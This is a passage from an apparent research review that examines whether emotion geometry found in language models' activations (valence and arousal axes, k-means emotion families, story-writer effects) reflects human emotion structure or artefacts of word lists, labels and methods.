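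A second objection is that some words on these lists may not describe emotions. In 1987 Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Mark Foss examined about 500 words from the research literature on emotion, and argued that the clearest emotion terms refer to mental conditions, not bodily ones. By that standard, the three words at the bottom of Russell's circle, "sleepy", "tired" and "droopy" (between 257 and 272 degrees), are poor examples. Without them the circle would have a gap between "bored" and "calm", and the arousal axis would lose its lowest point. The 171-word list used with Claude and Gemma also includes "sleepy" and "worn out".

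The main reply is that two dimensions appear in more than one kind of data. Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, cite studies of self-reported feelings, the meanings of affect words in many cultures, and ratings of facial expressions. The evidence from faces is the most useful here because it need not involve emotion words. Russell describes a 1962 experiment in which Robert Abelson and Vello Sermat asked people only how similar pairs of facial expressions were. The map made from their answers had one axis for pleasantness and another that combined tension with attention. These findings make it unlikely that Russell's word list alone produced the two dimensions, but they do not show that two are enough.

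### Rated features and film clips

Two later studies used different material and found more structure. In 2007 Johnny Fontaine, Klaus Scherer and colleagues asked speakers of Dutch, English and French how well 144 features applied to 24 emotion words. The features covered people's appraisals of events, bodily changes, expressions, urges to act, feelings and attempts to control the emotion. They found four dimensions, which were, in order, pleasantness, potency (which is close to dominance), arousal and unpredictability.

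If arousal is only the third dimension of human emotion words, a model with arousal on PC3 may resemble people as closely as one with arousal on PC2. But Fontaine's result also depends on a list, in this case of questions. Asking more questions about control gives potency more variance, just as adding sad words to a list of emotions gives valence more variance. Russell's sorting task avoided this problem by letting people decide what made two words similar, but it could miss distinctions that did not occur to them.

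In 2017 Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner showed viewers 2,185 short video clips, instead of words, and asked what each clip made them feel. They found 27 distinct categories of emotion with gradual transitions between them. Category labels such as amusement captured the reports better than valence and arousal did. One reason may be that clips evoke experiences that a list of moods leaves out. Another is that viewers chose from 34 categories that the researchers had supplied, so far more than two dimensions could appear. Cowen later co-authored GoEmotions, whose 27 labels only partly match the 27 categories from the clips.

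Studies of human emotion therefore provide no single structure for a model to match. Russell's 28 words support two dimensions, Fontaine's features support four, and the clips support 27 categories. A study that finds a circumplex in a model and compares it only with pleasure and arousal ratings cannot detect a mismatch on potency or unpredictability.

### Three sets of ratings for one axis

The choice of source matters even among word ratings for the same quality. Hollowell compared Gemma's PC2 with arousal in three sets of ratings. He gives the interval for the 1977 ratings, and the other two are approximations calculated from the correlation and the number of emotions each set covers.

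| Human ratings | Emotions covered, of 171 | Correlation of PC2 with arousal | Approximate 95% interval | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Mehrabian | 45 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.80 | 45% |
| Warriner and colleagues | 126 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.62 | 25% |
| NRC-VAD | 161 | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 41% |

PC2 is the same in all three rows, yet it explains 45% of the variation in one set of arousal ratings and 25% in another. The intervals overlap, so chance could account for the difference. The rows also differ in both raters and words, so it is unclear which of the two matters. Recalculating all three correlations using only the emotions rated in all three sets would hold the words constant.

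Noise in the ratings also limits how high any correlation with them can be. If the two groups of raters that Westbury and colleagues compared were equally noisy, a perfect measure of arousal would correlate with either group's ratings at √0.51, or about 0.71, and a perfect measure of valence at √0.81, or 0.90. These limits are based on a general vocabulary, and people probably agree more about emotion words, which differ more widely in arousal. Still, a correlation of 0.67 with arousal may be closer to its limit than one of 0.72 with valence.

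### When the ratings form a V

People rate very positive and very negative words as more arousing than neutral ones, so ordinary vocabulary forms a U or a V when plotted with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, note that psychologists have increasingly adopted this shape instead of a circle centred on neutral feeling. They attribute the shape to the typical distribution of human emotions, in which stronger valence goes with higher arousal.

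A word list can produce the same V shape by leaving out parts of the circle. The previous section placed eight words evenly around a circle, with "happy" at (1, 0) and "sleepy" at (0, −1). Across those eight words, the strength of valence (its distance from zero in either direction) has a correlation of exactly zero with arousal. If a researcher drops "astonished", "bored" and "calm", the remaining five words form a V with "sleepy" at the bottom, and the correlation rises to 0.63. Russell's list had six words for quiet, pleasant states ("calm", "relaxed", "satisfied", "at ease", "content" and "serene"), which fill a region that a V leaves empty.

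Choi and Weber looked for the V in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model to name the emotion in GoEmotions comments and kept the activations for the comments it labelled correctly. They kept only emotions with at least 100 correct answers, which left 20 for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, counting neutral as one. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between the two. They then used multidimensional scaling to map the emotions from these distances.

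On the maps, neutral text lay near the point of a V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Choi and Weber then rotated and rescaled each map to fit human ratings from ANEW, a standard set of word norms, which covered 17 of the 28 GoEmotions classes. The fit was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32, and 34 of the 80 layers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger assistant-trained model. They also checked the maps with Isomap, which measures distance along a curved surface instead of straight across it. When they reduced the map to a single line, Isomap preserved each emotion's neighbours better than ordinary scaling did, as expected if it had straightened out a V. With more dimensions, the two methods performed about equally well. Choi and Weber conclude that the curvature is modest and that linear methods remain a good approximation.

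The V is weaker evidence for an arousal axis than it seems. Classifier accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so beyond a certain point it stops increasing as emotions become more different. If five emotions differed only in valence, and classifiers separated neighbours with 80% accuracy, emotions two steps apart with 95%, and more distant pairs perfectly, multidimensional scaling would put them at (−0.43, 0.34), (−0.38, −0.12), (0, −0.44), (0.38, −0.12) and (0.43, 0.34). These points form a V with the neutral emotion at the bottom, although the emotions do not differ in arousal. Gemma's classifiers averaged above 90% accuracy in every layer, so this effect could well be present. Choi and Weber report that their main findings also hold with cosine distances, but the five-word valence scale in the second section formed a horseshoe without classifiers.

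Some details of the Gemma and Mistral maps also suggest that the vertical axis reflects strength of valence more than arousal. Sadness, usually a low-arousal state, lies in the upper left with anger and disgust. The comparison with ANEW cannot rule this out because it tests the whole map at once, so a good match on valence could make the fit significant even if the vertical axis had little to do with arousal.

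Hollowell finds only a faint version of the V in Gemma 2 27B. Across the 171 emotions, strength of valence correlates with PC2 at 0.24, so it explains about 6% of the variation in PC2. His list includes quiet, pleasant words such as "serene" and "peaceful", which GoEmotions lacks, so the difference between the two studies may come from their word lists. The studies also used different model sizes, texts and methods, and nobody has yet varied the list alone.

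### What raters and models have in common

Agreement between people and models also has a circularity problem, however well researchers choose the norms. Raters learned what "gloomy" means largely from how other people use the word, and a language model learned from text that records the same usage. People can rate "gloomy" as unpleasant and low in arousal without feeling gloomy, just as someone who has never been seasick can rate "seasick" as unpleasant. If both the raters and the model have learned the meanings of the words, the ratings and vectors should agree whether or not either reflects felt emotion. The agreement is therefore good evidence that a model has learned word meanings, but by itself it isn't evidence of anything more.

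Psychologists faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Russell found nearly the same circle in judgements of similarity and in reports of current feelings. He discusses the common view that similarity judgements reveal "merely semantic structures", while reports of current feelings reveal the structure of experience. He explained the match by proposing that people interpret their own states with the same mental categories they use to understand words and faces, and that an emotion becomes an experience only after this interpretation. On this account, similarity judgements provide evidence about human experience.

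This defence does not apply to a model, because it requires an internal state to interpret. A person filling in Russell's questionnaire had a mood that day, whereas Gemma's vectors come from stories about fictional characters. The same map could arise from knowledge of how people describe moods.

Human self-reports also contain information that word meanings do not. Ratings of pleasure and arousal for Russell's 28 words correlated at only 0.03, but students' reports of their own pleasure and arousal correlated at 0.36. He suggests that this is because some states are more frequent than others. The students reported more boredom than anger and more delight than tranquillity. Boredom combines low pleasure with low arousal, and delight combines high pleasure with high arousal. Barrett (2004) adds that people differ in what she calls emotional granularity. Some use "sad" and "angry" for clearly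 distinct experiences, while others make coarser distinctions. Average word ratings do not show these frequencies or individual differences, so a model can match the averages perfectly without capturing either.

Comparing models with self-reports instead of word ratings would not fully solve the problem, because people also write about how often they are bored, and a model could learn those frequencies from text. Human data that are not expressed in words are a better test. Choi and Weber report a similar parabolic layout in recordings of electrical activity in the human brain (EEG), which avoid word ratings. The match still depends on the V shape, which a single valence scale can produce in either set of data.

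## Emotion families and the number of words in each

Basic-emotion theories predict that emotions fall into a few distinct families with little in between. The emotion vectors of both Claude and Gemma cluster into recognisable groups such as joy, anger and fear, but a clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the data contain any. These groups are evidence for basic emotions only if gaps separate them and the gaps stay in the same places when a researcher changes the word list or the number of groups.

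### Cutting a circle into groups

Sofroniew and colleagues set the number of k-means groups to ten, and Hollowell used the same number for Gemma. The algorithm assigns each emotion vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. It divides the vectors into groups even if they have no natural grouping.

The eight emotion words on an even ring have no gaps that would separate them into families. With four groups, one of the best solutions pairs neighbours, putting "happy" with "excited", "astonished" with "afraid", "sad" with "bored", and "sleepy" with "calm". Moving every boundary along by one word gives an equally good solution, with pairs such as "excited" and "astonished". Both solutions look like sensible emotion families, but they have no pair in common, and their adjusted Rand index (ARI) is −0.17,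 which is worse than chance.

If the list also contains four synonyms of "afraid" in the same position, two solutions still tie. One groups the five fear words with "astonished", the other groups them with "sad", and they pair the remaining words differently. But the five fear words stay together in both, so the ARI rises to 0.39. Fear now looks like the only stable family, although the positions on the ring are as evenly spaced as before.

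Groups can also account for most of the variance when there are no categories. If emotions were spread continuously around a circle, four groups would account for 81% of the variance, six for 91% and ten for 97%. The gains shrink smoothly, without the sudden stop that researchers using the "elbow method" look for when choosing the number of groups.

*HICEM* (2022) used the elbow method to choose 15 groups for emotion words in several languages, and these groups broadly captured Ekman's six basic emotions in each language. This is weak support for a theory of six basic emotions, because the other nine groups also need explaining. In the same study, words containing one particular written character clustered apart from the rest, so a group can also reflect spelling.

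### Gemma's ten families

Hollowell's ten families contain between 4 and 32 words. The largest covers low moods, followed by fear (29 words), joy (24) and anger (17). The smallest consists of "droopy", "sleepy", "sluggish" and "tired". He repeated the clustering with 50 random seeds, which change the starting centres, and compared the results with one another and with Claude's published families.

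| Comparison | ARI |
|---|---|
| Pairs of Gemma runs, average | 0.686 |
| Pairs of Gemma runs, lowest | 0.467 |
| Reported Gemma run and other Gemma runs, average | 0.622 |
| Gemma runs and Claude's families, average | 0.660 |
| Reported Gemma run and Claude's families | 0.547 |

Gemma's families match Claude's almost as closely as Gemma's families from different runs match each other. Most of the apparent difference between the two models could therefore be noise from the algorithm. The single run that Hollowell reports in full understates the match because it is less typical than most. Claude's published families are also only one partition, and nobody outside Anthropic can check how much they vary between runs because the company hasn't released the vectors.

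The match is uneven across families. Hollowell measured it with the Jaccard index, the number of words two families share divided by the number that appear in either. Joy scores 0.83, anger 0.68 and fear 0.63, and the other seven families match less well. Claude's fear family includes words that Gemma's reported run puts under astonishment, and Claude's anger family includes words of contempt that belong to a separate family in Gemma. Gemma's run also merges hope with contentment. These differences are not independent, because the number of groups is fixed at ten and any extra split requires a merger elsewhere.

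The ARI is also sensitive to family size, since it counts pairs of words. A family of n words contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 29 fear words form 406 pairs and the four fatigue words form 6. Joy, anger and fear account for 818 (47%) of the 1,730 within-family pairs in Hollowell's reported run. Adding synonyms to any of these three stable families would probably raise the average agreement between runs, as the extra fear words did on the ring.

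### Stable emotions or many synonyms

The list of 171 words has many more words for some emotions than for others. In Gemma, "afraid" has cosines above 0.98 with "scared" and "frightened", and 0.933 with "terrified". These words form a dense group partly because the list contains all of them. The closest word to "infatuated", whose family changes most between runs, is "aroused", at 0.548, and its cosine with every other word is 0.28 or less. The list does not include "smitten" or "besotted", which would probably have given "infatuated" a family.

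Size alone cannot explain stability, because the largest family, low mood, is not among the three stable ones. It includes words as different as "bored", "grief-stricken", "nostalgic" and "docile", so each word has fewer near-synonyms. Near-synonyms do not guarantee stability either. Although the list also includes "humiliated" and "ashamed", the six least stable words include "embarrassed" and "mortified", which are close in meaning. They may lie between the guilt and fear families, where a small change in the centres can move them.

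Hollowell also measured how tight each family is by calculating the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its own family. This measure has a ceiling in small families. A word in a family of four has only three fellow members, so its share can't exceed 0.30. The table shows each published figure divided by its ceiling.

| Family | Words | Neighbours in the same family | Highest possible | Share of the maximum |
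|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 17 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fear | 29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Warmth | 8 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Astonishment | 12 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Fatigue | 4 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

Fatigue is the loosest family in the table by raw score, but relative to its ceiling it is nearly as tight as anger. Hollowell attributes its low score to its size. Anyone who used the raw scores to judge which emotions are fundamental would rank fatigue last because the list has only four words for it. The astonishment family, by contrast, is loose even relative to its ceiling.

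Different material also gives a different set of compact emotions. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) plotted GoEmotions comments after merging the dataset's 27 labels into Ekman's six. Comments expressing disgust, fear and sadness tended to cluster, while those expressing anger, joy and surprise spread out. Joy and anger are two of Gemma's three stable families. The comparison is loose, because the plots show 500 individual comments flattened to two dimensions, whereas Gemma's vectors are averages over 1,200 stories. Still, if joy and anger were compact by nature, they should be at least fairly compact in both.

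Three changes to the list could separate the emotion from its synonyms:

- **Equal numbers.** The researcher draws the same number of words, say four, from each family, repeats the clustering for many such draws, and checks whether joy, anger and fear are still the most stable. An outside thesaurus should define the families, because using Gemma's own families would build the answer into the test.
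- **One word per family.** This leaves k-means nothing to group, but it shows whether the distances between families vary gradually or are roughly equal. Wholly separate categories could be equally far apart, while a continuum would place fear closer to surprise than to calm.
- **Added synonyms.** If adding four synonyms of "infatuated" made it part of a stable family, the original instability would have come from the list.

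Ciani and colleagues use a technique that would help with the first two. They group words by their similarity in the WordNet dictionary and put each whole group into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a predictor could get "peaceful" right because it was trained on "calm". A clustering study could use the same groups to decide which words to count as one.

### Labels that the researcher supplies

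Many studies start with labelled texts and train a classifier to tell the labels apart. The number of labels the researcher supplies therefore sets the number of emotions the classifier outputs. With 4,608 numbers per text, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups among up to 4,609 texts, even if the groups are random. Testing on new texts removes this problem, but success on new texts shows only that the labels are predictable, not that the emotions have boundaries where the labels do.

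Suppose texts are spread evenly around a circle of emotions and a classifier can estimate each text's position with an average error of 6 degrees. If the researcher divides the circle into six labels of 60 degrees, the classifier will mislabel about 10% of the texts, almost all of them near a boundary. With eight labels of 45 degrees, it will mislabel about 13%. The researcher could rotate all the boundaries without changing these error rates, so accuracies of 90% and 87% would not show that there are six or eight basic emotions, even though they would look like good support.

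Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, show how far training can impose different arrangements on the same texts. They used up to twelve emotion labels, including joy, fear, boredom and calmness, and added a trainable layer to existing language models. One training objective, SINCERE, pushes texts with different labels apart and treats every pair of labels alike. Another, CircularCSE, pushes each pair of labels towards the angle between them on a circumplex that the researchers specified.

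They then ran k-means with as many groups as labels and scored the result with the V-measure, which reaches its maximum of 1 when each group contains a single label and each label falls in a single group. They also correlated the distances between labels with distances derived from the circumplex, which include an extra penalty for pairs that differ in valence, so even a perfect circle would score below 1. The figures are averages over four datasets for the version with a standard layer.

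| Model | Training | V-measure | Correlation with the circumplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | None | 0.342 | 0.574 |
| mE5 | Equal separation | 0.760 | 0.317 |
| mE5 | Circular | 0.717 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | None | 0.495 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Equal separation | 0.756 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Circular | 0.643 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.094 | 0.217 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Equal separation | 0.725 | 0.358 |
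| Llama-3.2-3B | Circular | 0.579 | 0.728 |

Training the models to arrange emotions in a circle lowers V-measure by 0.04 to 0.15 compared with training them to separate emotions equally. In the two embedding models, mE5 and Qwen3, equal separation also weakens the resemblance to the circumplex that they had before training. Reporting only the clusters could therefore suggest that emotions are distinct categories, and reporting only the correlations could suggest that they form a circle, but either result would reflect the training objective more than the emotions.

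Arranging labels on a circle lowers performance for a geometric reason. Twelve labels evenly spaced on a ring are 30 degrees apart, whereas a space with many dimensions has room to put every pair at about 90 degrees. With four labels, neighbours on the ring are already 90 degrees apart, so little is lost. Yamauchi and Aizawa found this pattern in mE5, where circular training kept pace when there were few labels or few dimensions and fell behind as either number grew. The loss therefore reflects how many labels fit on a ring, and it would apply equally to the twelve months.

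Clean clusters may also depend on who wrote the texts. With equal separation, mE5 reached a V-measure of 0.917 on texts written by language models and 0.621 on a dataset drawn largely from social media, even though the second dataset had only nine labels, which should have made it easier. Yamauchi and Aizawa suggest that synthetic texts are less varied and less ambiguous, so generating texts to order may itself create some of the separation.

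### Unequal numbers of texts

Sofroniew and colleagues used the same number of stories for every emotion. GoEmotions, by contrast, has far more comments for some labels than for others, and Yamauchi and Aizawa note a particular shortage of negative comments. They discarded comments from the larger categories until all were the same size. Without that step, the imbalance would affect the averages, the classifier and the accuracy score.

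Averages over few texts are noisier. Suppose a category's true emotion vector is 1 unit long, and individual comments typically lie 10 units from their category's average because they differ in topic and style. Averaging 2,500 comments leaves an error of about 10/√2,500, or 0.2 units, while averaging 64 comments for a rare emotion leaves an error of 1.25. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the error points almost at right angles to the true vector, so the rare emotion's estimated vector would be about 1.6 units long and have a cosine of only 0.62 with the true vector. The rare emotion would look far from all the others, and k-means might well give it a group of its own.

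Similar noise can affect studies that collect words instead of comments. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built a set of associated words for each of 26 preselected emotions. The English sets averaged 290 words, with a standard deviation of 196. A set one standard deviation above the average would have about five times as many words as a set one below it, and an average over the smaller set would be more than twice as noisy.

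Classifiers learn how common each label is in the training data, as well as the wording associated with it. If a dataset had forty times as many comments for joy as for grief, a well-calibrated classifier would choose grief over joy only when a comment's wording was more than forty times as likely in a grief comment as in a joy comment. Rare emotions would then seem to merge into common ones. In the GoEmotions tests by Ciani and colleagues, all twelve models had higher precision (the share of a label's predictions that are correct) than recall (the share of a label's comments that the classifier finds). The best had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.53. Classifiers that assign uncommon labels only on strong evidence would produce this gap, although ambiguous comments could also contribute.

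Unequal label counts also change the baseline for accuracy. Suppose a third of the comments are neutral and the rest are divided among six emotions. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right 33% of the time, more than twice the 14% expected from guessing evenly among seven labels. The macro-averaged F1 score guards against this by combining precision and recall for each label and then averaging the labels equally. This classifier would score only 0.07. The same problem affects methods that, like Choi and Weber's, measure the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier tells them apart. If the pair is unbalanced, accuracy rises and the emotions look further apart.

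### Comparing theories of emotion

Ciani and colleagues tested the same twelve text-embedding models against three theories. They trained predictors on the models' embeddings and scored them on held-out data. For ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, the best model explained 68% of the variation. For the intensities of Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions, the best explained 54%. For Ekman's six emotions plus neutral, the best macro-averaged F1 score was 0.60.

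These scores do not show that the dimensional theory fits best, because each theory came with its own dataset. The valence ratings cover about 55,000 words and phrases, the Plutchik intensities cover fewer than 6,000 words, and the Ekman labels apply to whole comments. Ciani and colleagues attribute the lower Plutchik score to the smaller dataset and the larger number of scales. An F1 score also cannot be compared with a share of variation. A fairer test would take the words that appear in both word lists, use the same training and test words for both theories, and compare how well each theory predicts the distances between the words' embeddings.

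### What would favour categories

Evidence for categories would be strongest if the same number of groups gave a clear elbow on several independent word lists with few synonyms. The space between the families would also have to be empty for some reason other than a lack of words for it. After training a model on twelve labels, Yamauchi and Aizawa mapped all 38 labels in one of their datasets and found few near boredom and calmness. They suggest using such maps to find emotions that a dataset has neglected, so a gap may reflect the choice of labels.

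Researchers can deliberately fill the gaps between emotion families with words that express two emotions. In the word list that Ciani and colleagues used for Plutchik's theory, about 19% of the entries, or roughly 1,100 words, have ratings for exactly two emotions. Words that people rate as expressing fear and surprise equally are good test cases. If emotions form a continuum, the vectors for these words should lie about halfway between the two families, whereas if emotions form categories, each word should fall clearly on one side.

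Averaging over stories could blur this result. If half the stories for such a word conveyed fear and the other half surprise, the average would lie halfway between the two families, even if every story clearly belonged to one of them. The test therefore has to use the activations for individual stories, where two clumps would favour categories and a single clump in the middle would favour a continuum. Gemma's "restless" and "bored" change families from run to run, as a continuum predicts, but averaged vectors cannot rule out a mixture of stories from different families. Hollowell released the averaged vectors and a sample of only 300 stories, so this test would need a new extraction that keeps the activation for each story.

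## Single words, scenarios and who wrote the stories

Studies can use the same emotion list and the same human ratings but give a model very different material, such as the bare word "gloomy", a Reddit comment that annotators labelled as sad, or a paragraph about a man sitting in an unlit kitchen. An emotion vector captures anything that consistently distinguishes one emotion's texts from the others, including features unrelated to emotion.

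### What each format adds

| Format | What an activation can reflect besides the emotion |
|---|---|
| Isolated emotion word | How common the word is, how many tokens it takes, its other senses |
| Question about an emotion | The answer the model is about to give |
| Sentence labelled by people | The topics, slang and habits of the people who wrote the sentences |
| Third-person passage | Plot, setting and the author's stock phrases |
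| Story the model writes itself | All of the above for passages, plus the prompt, the assigned role and chance choices of wording |

An isolated word comes with no context to show which sense is meant. "Content" is on Russell's list of 28 affect words, but in most modern text it means subject matter. A common word such as "happy" is usually a single token, but "grief-stricken" takes several, so the activation at its last token may mostly reflect "stricken".

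A question such as "How pleasant is gloom, from 1 to 9?" makes clear which sense of the word is meant. The rest of the wording is the same for every emotion, so subtracting the average activation removes its effect. But the activation at the end of the question also determines the model's answer, so an axis that separated emotions rated "2" from emotions rated "8" would correlate with valence even if it represented only numbers.

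Labelled sentences come from real writers, but their topics tend to differ between emotions. If Reddit users mostly express fear when discussing horror films, the fear vector will partly represent films. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same premises for every emotion's stories, but those stories share one author's habits. If that author always gives frightened characters sweaty palms, the fear vector will partly represent that detail too.

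Texts that the model writes itself need more care, because the difference between "comprehension" and "generation" is easy to misread. A language model computes a token's activation from that token and everything before it, so identical text up to that point gives the same activation, apart from rounding, whether the model produced the text or a researcher supplied it. Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from the text, the prompt or the token at which the researcher records the activation. Of these, the prompt matters most for word statistics. If it asks for a story about a fearful person, "fearful" stays in the context even if the story never uses the word. Researchers can avoid this by running the finished story back through the model without the prompt.

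### Isolated words and sentences that name the emotion

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* examines isolated English and Chinese words in the assistant-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent an activation with a few of many thousands of features. For each of the 26 emotions, they kept up to ten associated words whose features most resembled those of the emotion's label, so the selection itself made each core set compact.

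They then compressed the features of all the associated words, 9,215 in English and 6,780 in Chinese, to three dimensions. The maps showed gradients of valence and arousal, and each dimension correlated with both. The network that produced the maps was trained with the emotion labels, so the maps are not comparable with principal components, which use no labels. The labels do not fully explain the gradients, though, because they group "joyful" with "joyous" but contain no information that joy is closer to satisfaction than to fear.

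The researchers also trained a predictor to estimate human ratings of valence and arousal from the features, for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. It predicted valence better than arousal in both languages, and it was less accurate across languages than within one. The features common to both languages' emotion words did about as well as the complete set. Isolated words therefore carry information about both valence and arousal, but a predictor that can use any of thousands of features can find either one even if neither is among the leading axes. The weaker result for arousal matches Sun and colleagues' test on single words.

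In *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect*, Belaref, Sadok and colleagues (2026) repeated two of Russell's tasks with neural networks in place of students. They tested emotion terms, but used sentences and phrases as inputs. For the sorting task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 50 phrases, such as "I feel happy about the outcome", for each of Russell's 28 words. The researchers averaged the activations of RoBERTa, a text encoder with no emotion training, over each phrase and assigned the phrase to the nearest of Russell's eight categories.

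Of the 28 words, 21 fell within 30 degrees of Russell's positions. Random placement would put about five there, so the encoder does represent which feelings are alike. The researchers fixed the eight categories at 45-degree intervals beforehand and calculated each word's position from them, so the circle was not a finding. High arousal was also poorly separated. Of the 50 phrases for "aroused", 37 went to excitement and only one to arousal, and 24 of the 50 for "tense" went to excitement.

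The ordering task assumed less about the angles. For each of the eight category words, Belaref and colleagues collected 50 web sentences containing the word and averaged their representations. They then searched every possible arrangement of the words in a ring for the one with the most similar neighbours. The best ring matched Russell's except that "depressed" and "miserable" were swapped, a swap Russell's students also made. A random ring would have met the researchers' standard for a match only about one time in 840. But because every sentence contained the emotion word, similarities between the eight words' fixed vectors might have been enough to produce this order.

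In podcast recordings, the match was perfect for audio and for audio combined with text, but three positions were wrong for text alone. Before this test, the researchers used people's valence and arousal ratings to sort the clips into the eight categories, and discarded clips that fell between them. They also used encoders already trained to recognise emotion. The podcast results are therefore weak evidence about whether the circle would appear without human ratings.

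### Two models and two sets of stories

Hollowell used stories written by Claude, as Sofroniew and colleagues had, so neither study can show how much the choice of writer matters. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* by running two models on two sets of stories, one written by each model.

The models were Apertus-8B (32 layers), whose developers have published its training data and code as well as its weights, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers). Both have had assistant training. Each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, using nearly the same prompt as Sofroniew and colleagues, for a total of 1,539 stories per model, compared with 205,200 in the original study. Van der Ben and colleagues removed the directions that dominated 40 neutral texts, and at every layer compared PC1 with the human valence ratings in NRC-VAD and PC2 with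 its arousal ratings. The table gives the highest correlation in each series and its layer.

| Model tested | Writer of the stories | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.21 (layer 1) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.45 (layer 26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.20 (layer 40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.43 (layer 36) |

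Their prose gives slightly lower arousal peaks for each model on its own stories (0.17 for Apertus and 0.41 for Gemma), but the pattern is the same.

The arousal peaks average 0.44 on Gemma's stories and 0.21 on Apertus's, but they differ little between the models processing the stories, with averages of 0.33 for Apertus and 0.31 for Gemma. There is no sign that models show a clearer arousal axis on their own stories, where the peaks average 0.32, compared with 0.33 on the other model's. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the stories and not to a match between model and writer. They suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, but have not tested this.

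The comparison supports their conclusion about the writer, but it has several weaknesses as a measure of how well each model represents arousal:

- **Choosing the best layer.** The highest of many correlations is biased upwards. If the layers were independent and had no relation to arousal, the best of 31 to 40 would typically reach about 0.18. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the real chance level is lower, but a peak of 0.2 is still weak evidence of an arousal axis. At two-thirds of the depth, the rule in the original study, the arousal correlation in Apertus is 0.09 on its own stories and 0.22 on Gemma's. In Gemma it is 0.16 on Apertus's stories and 0.25 on its own. The writer's effect is still there, but smaller.
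- **Looking only at PC2.** As the earlier results on word lists showed, arousal can move to PC3 without becoming weaker. Apertus's stories may have given it a lower rank, not less information.
- **Too few stories to match topics.** With nine stories per emotion, no emotion can cover more than nine of the 100 topics. Some of the difference between two emotions may therefore come from their premises.
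- **Story length.** Gemma's stories average about 144 words and range from 81 to 298, while Apertus's average about 215 and range from 65 to 665. Anything that goes with length could contribute to the writer's effect.

Valence held up much better when the writer changed, but the layers where it appeared differed sharply between the models. In Apertus, PC1 had almost no correlation with valence until past the middle layers. In Gemma, on its own stories, the correlation fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. At two-thirds of Gemma's depth, it was 0.02 on Apertus's stories and 0.10 on Gemma's own, so a study that followed the original rule would have reported that the valence axis did not replicate.

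Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the emotion maps at different layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a method related to RSA that gives identical layouts a score of 1. No two layers of Gemma scored below 0.73, so the layout changed too little to explain the sudden fall. Another component may have replaced valence as PC1, but they did not check the lower components.

They also conclude from CKA that the emotion space does not depend on the story corpus, because the tables of layer-to-layer scores look alike for both sets of stories. This does not follow, because they used CKA only to compare layers within each set, never to compare the emotion space from one writer's stories with the space from the other's. The two spaces could be quite different and still produce similar tables, as long as each stayed the same from layer to layer.

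### Third-person passages and generated stories

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, gave the same short passages to twelve models with between one and eight billion parameters. The models were a base and an assistant-trained version from each of six families. The passages covered 21 categories, including "afraid", "brooding", "grateful" and "neutral", and were in the third person to avoid the role-play that first-person writing might introduce. To get a vector for each emotion, he averaged the last-token activations over its passages and subtracted the average over all 21 categories. For each model he used the layer where these vectors were, on average, least similar to one another.

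He then compared the models' tables of the 210 pairwise similarities. Among the assistant-trained models of five families, the rank correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83. Within each of these families, the base and assistant-trained versions correlated at 0.92 or more. The exception was Gemma-3 1B, whose base version correlated with the other models at only 0.17 to 0.25. Jeong attributes this to activations that point in almost the same direction for any text, which makes their cosines unreliable.

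The models that agreed had processed identical passages. Their agreement shows that different networks respond alike to the same texts, and some of it may reflect the passages more than the emotions. Jeong describes using several passages per emotion, but mentions 21 passages for the 21 categories in an appendix. If each emotion had only one passage, the "gloomy" vector would include whatever else the gloomy passage was about.

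Jeong also changed how he obtained the vectors for two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the generated version, the model wrote stories from templates and he recorded the activation halfway through each story. The figures are rank correlations between two similarity tables from the same model.

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person passages or generated stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
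| Eight implementation choices, both versions generated | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, both versions generated | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The eight choices were the number of prompts, the number of samples, whether the model chose words at random, the maximum length, the token recorded, the layer, whether the prompt used the model's chat format, and the average subtracted. Jeong changed all eight at once, so we cannot tell which mattered. He also describes one of the two versions as 16-bit in one place and 8-bit in another, so the comparison may include a change in precision.

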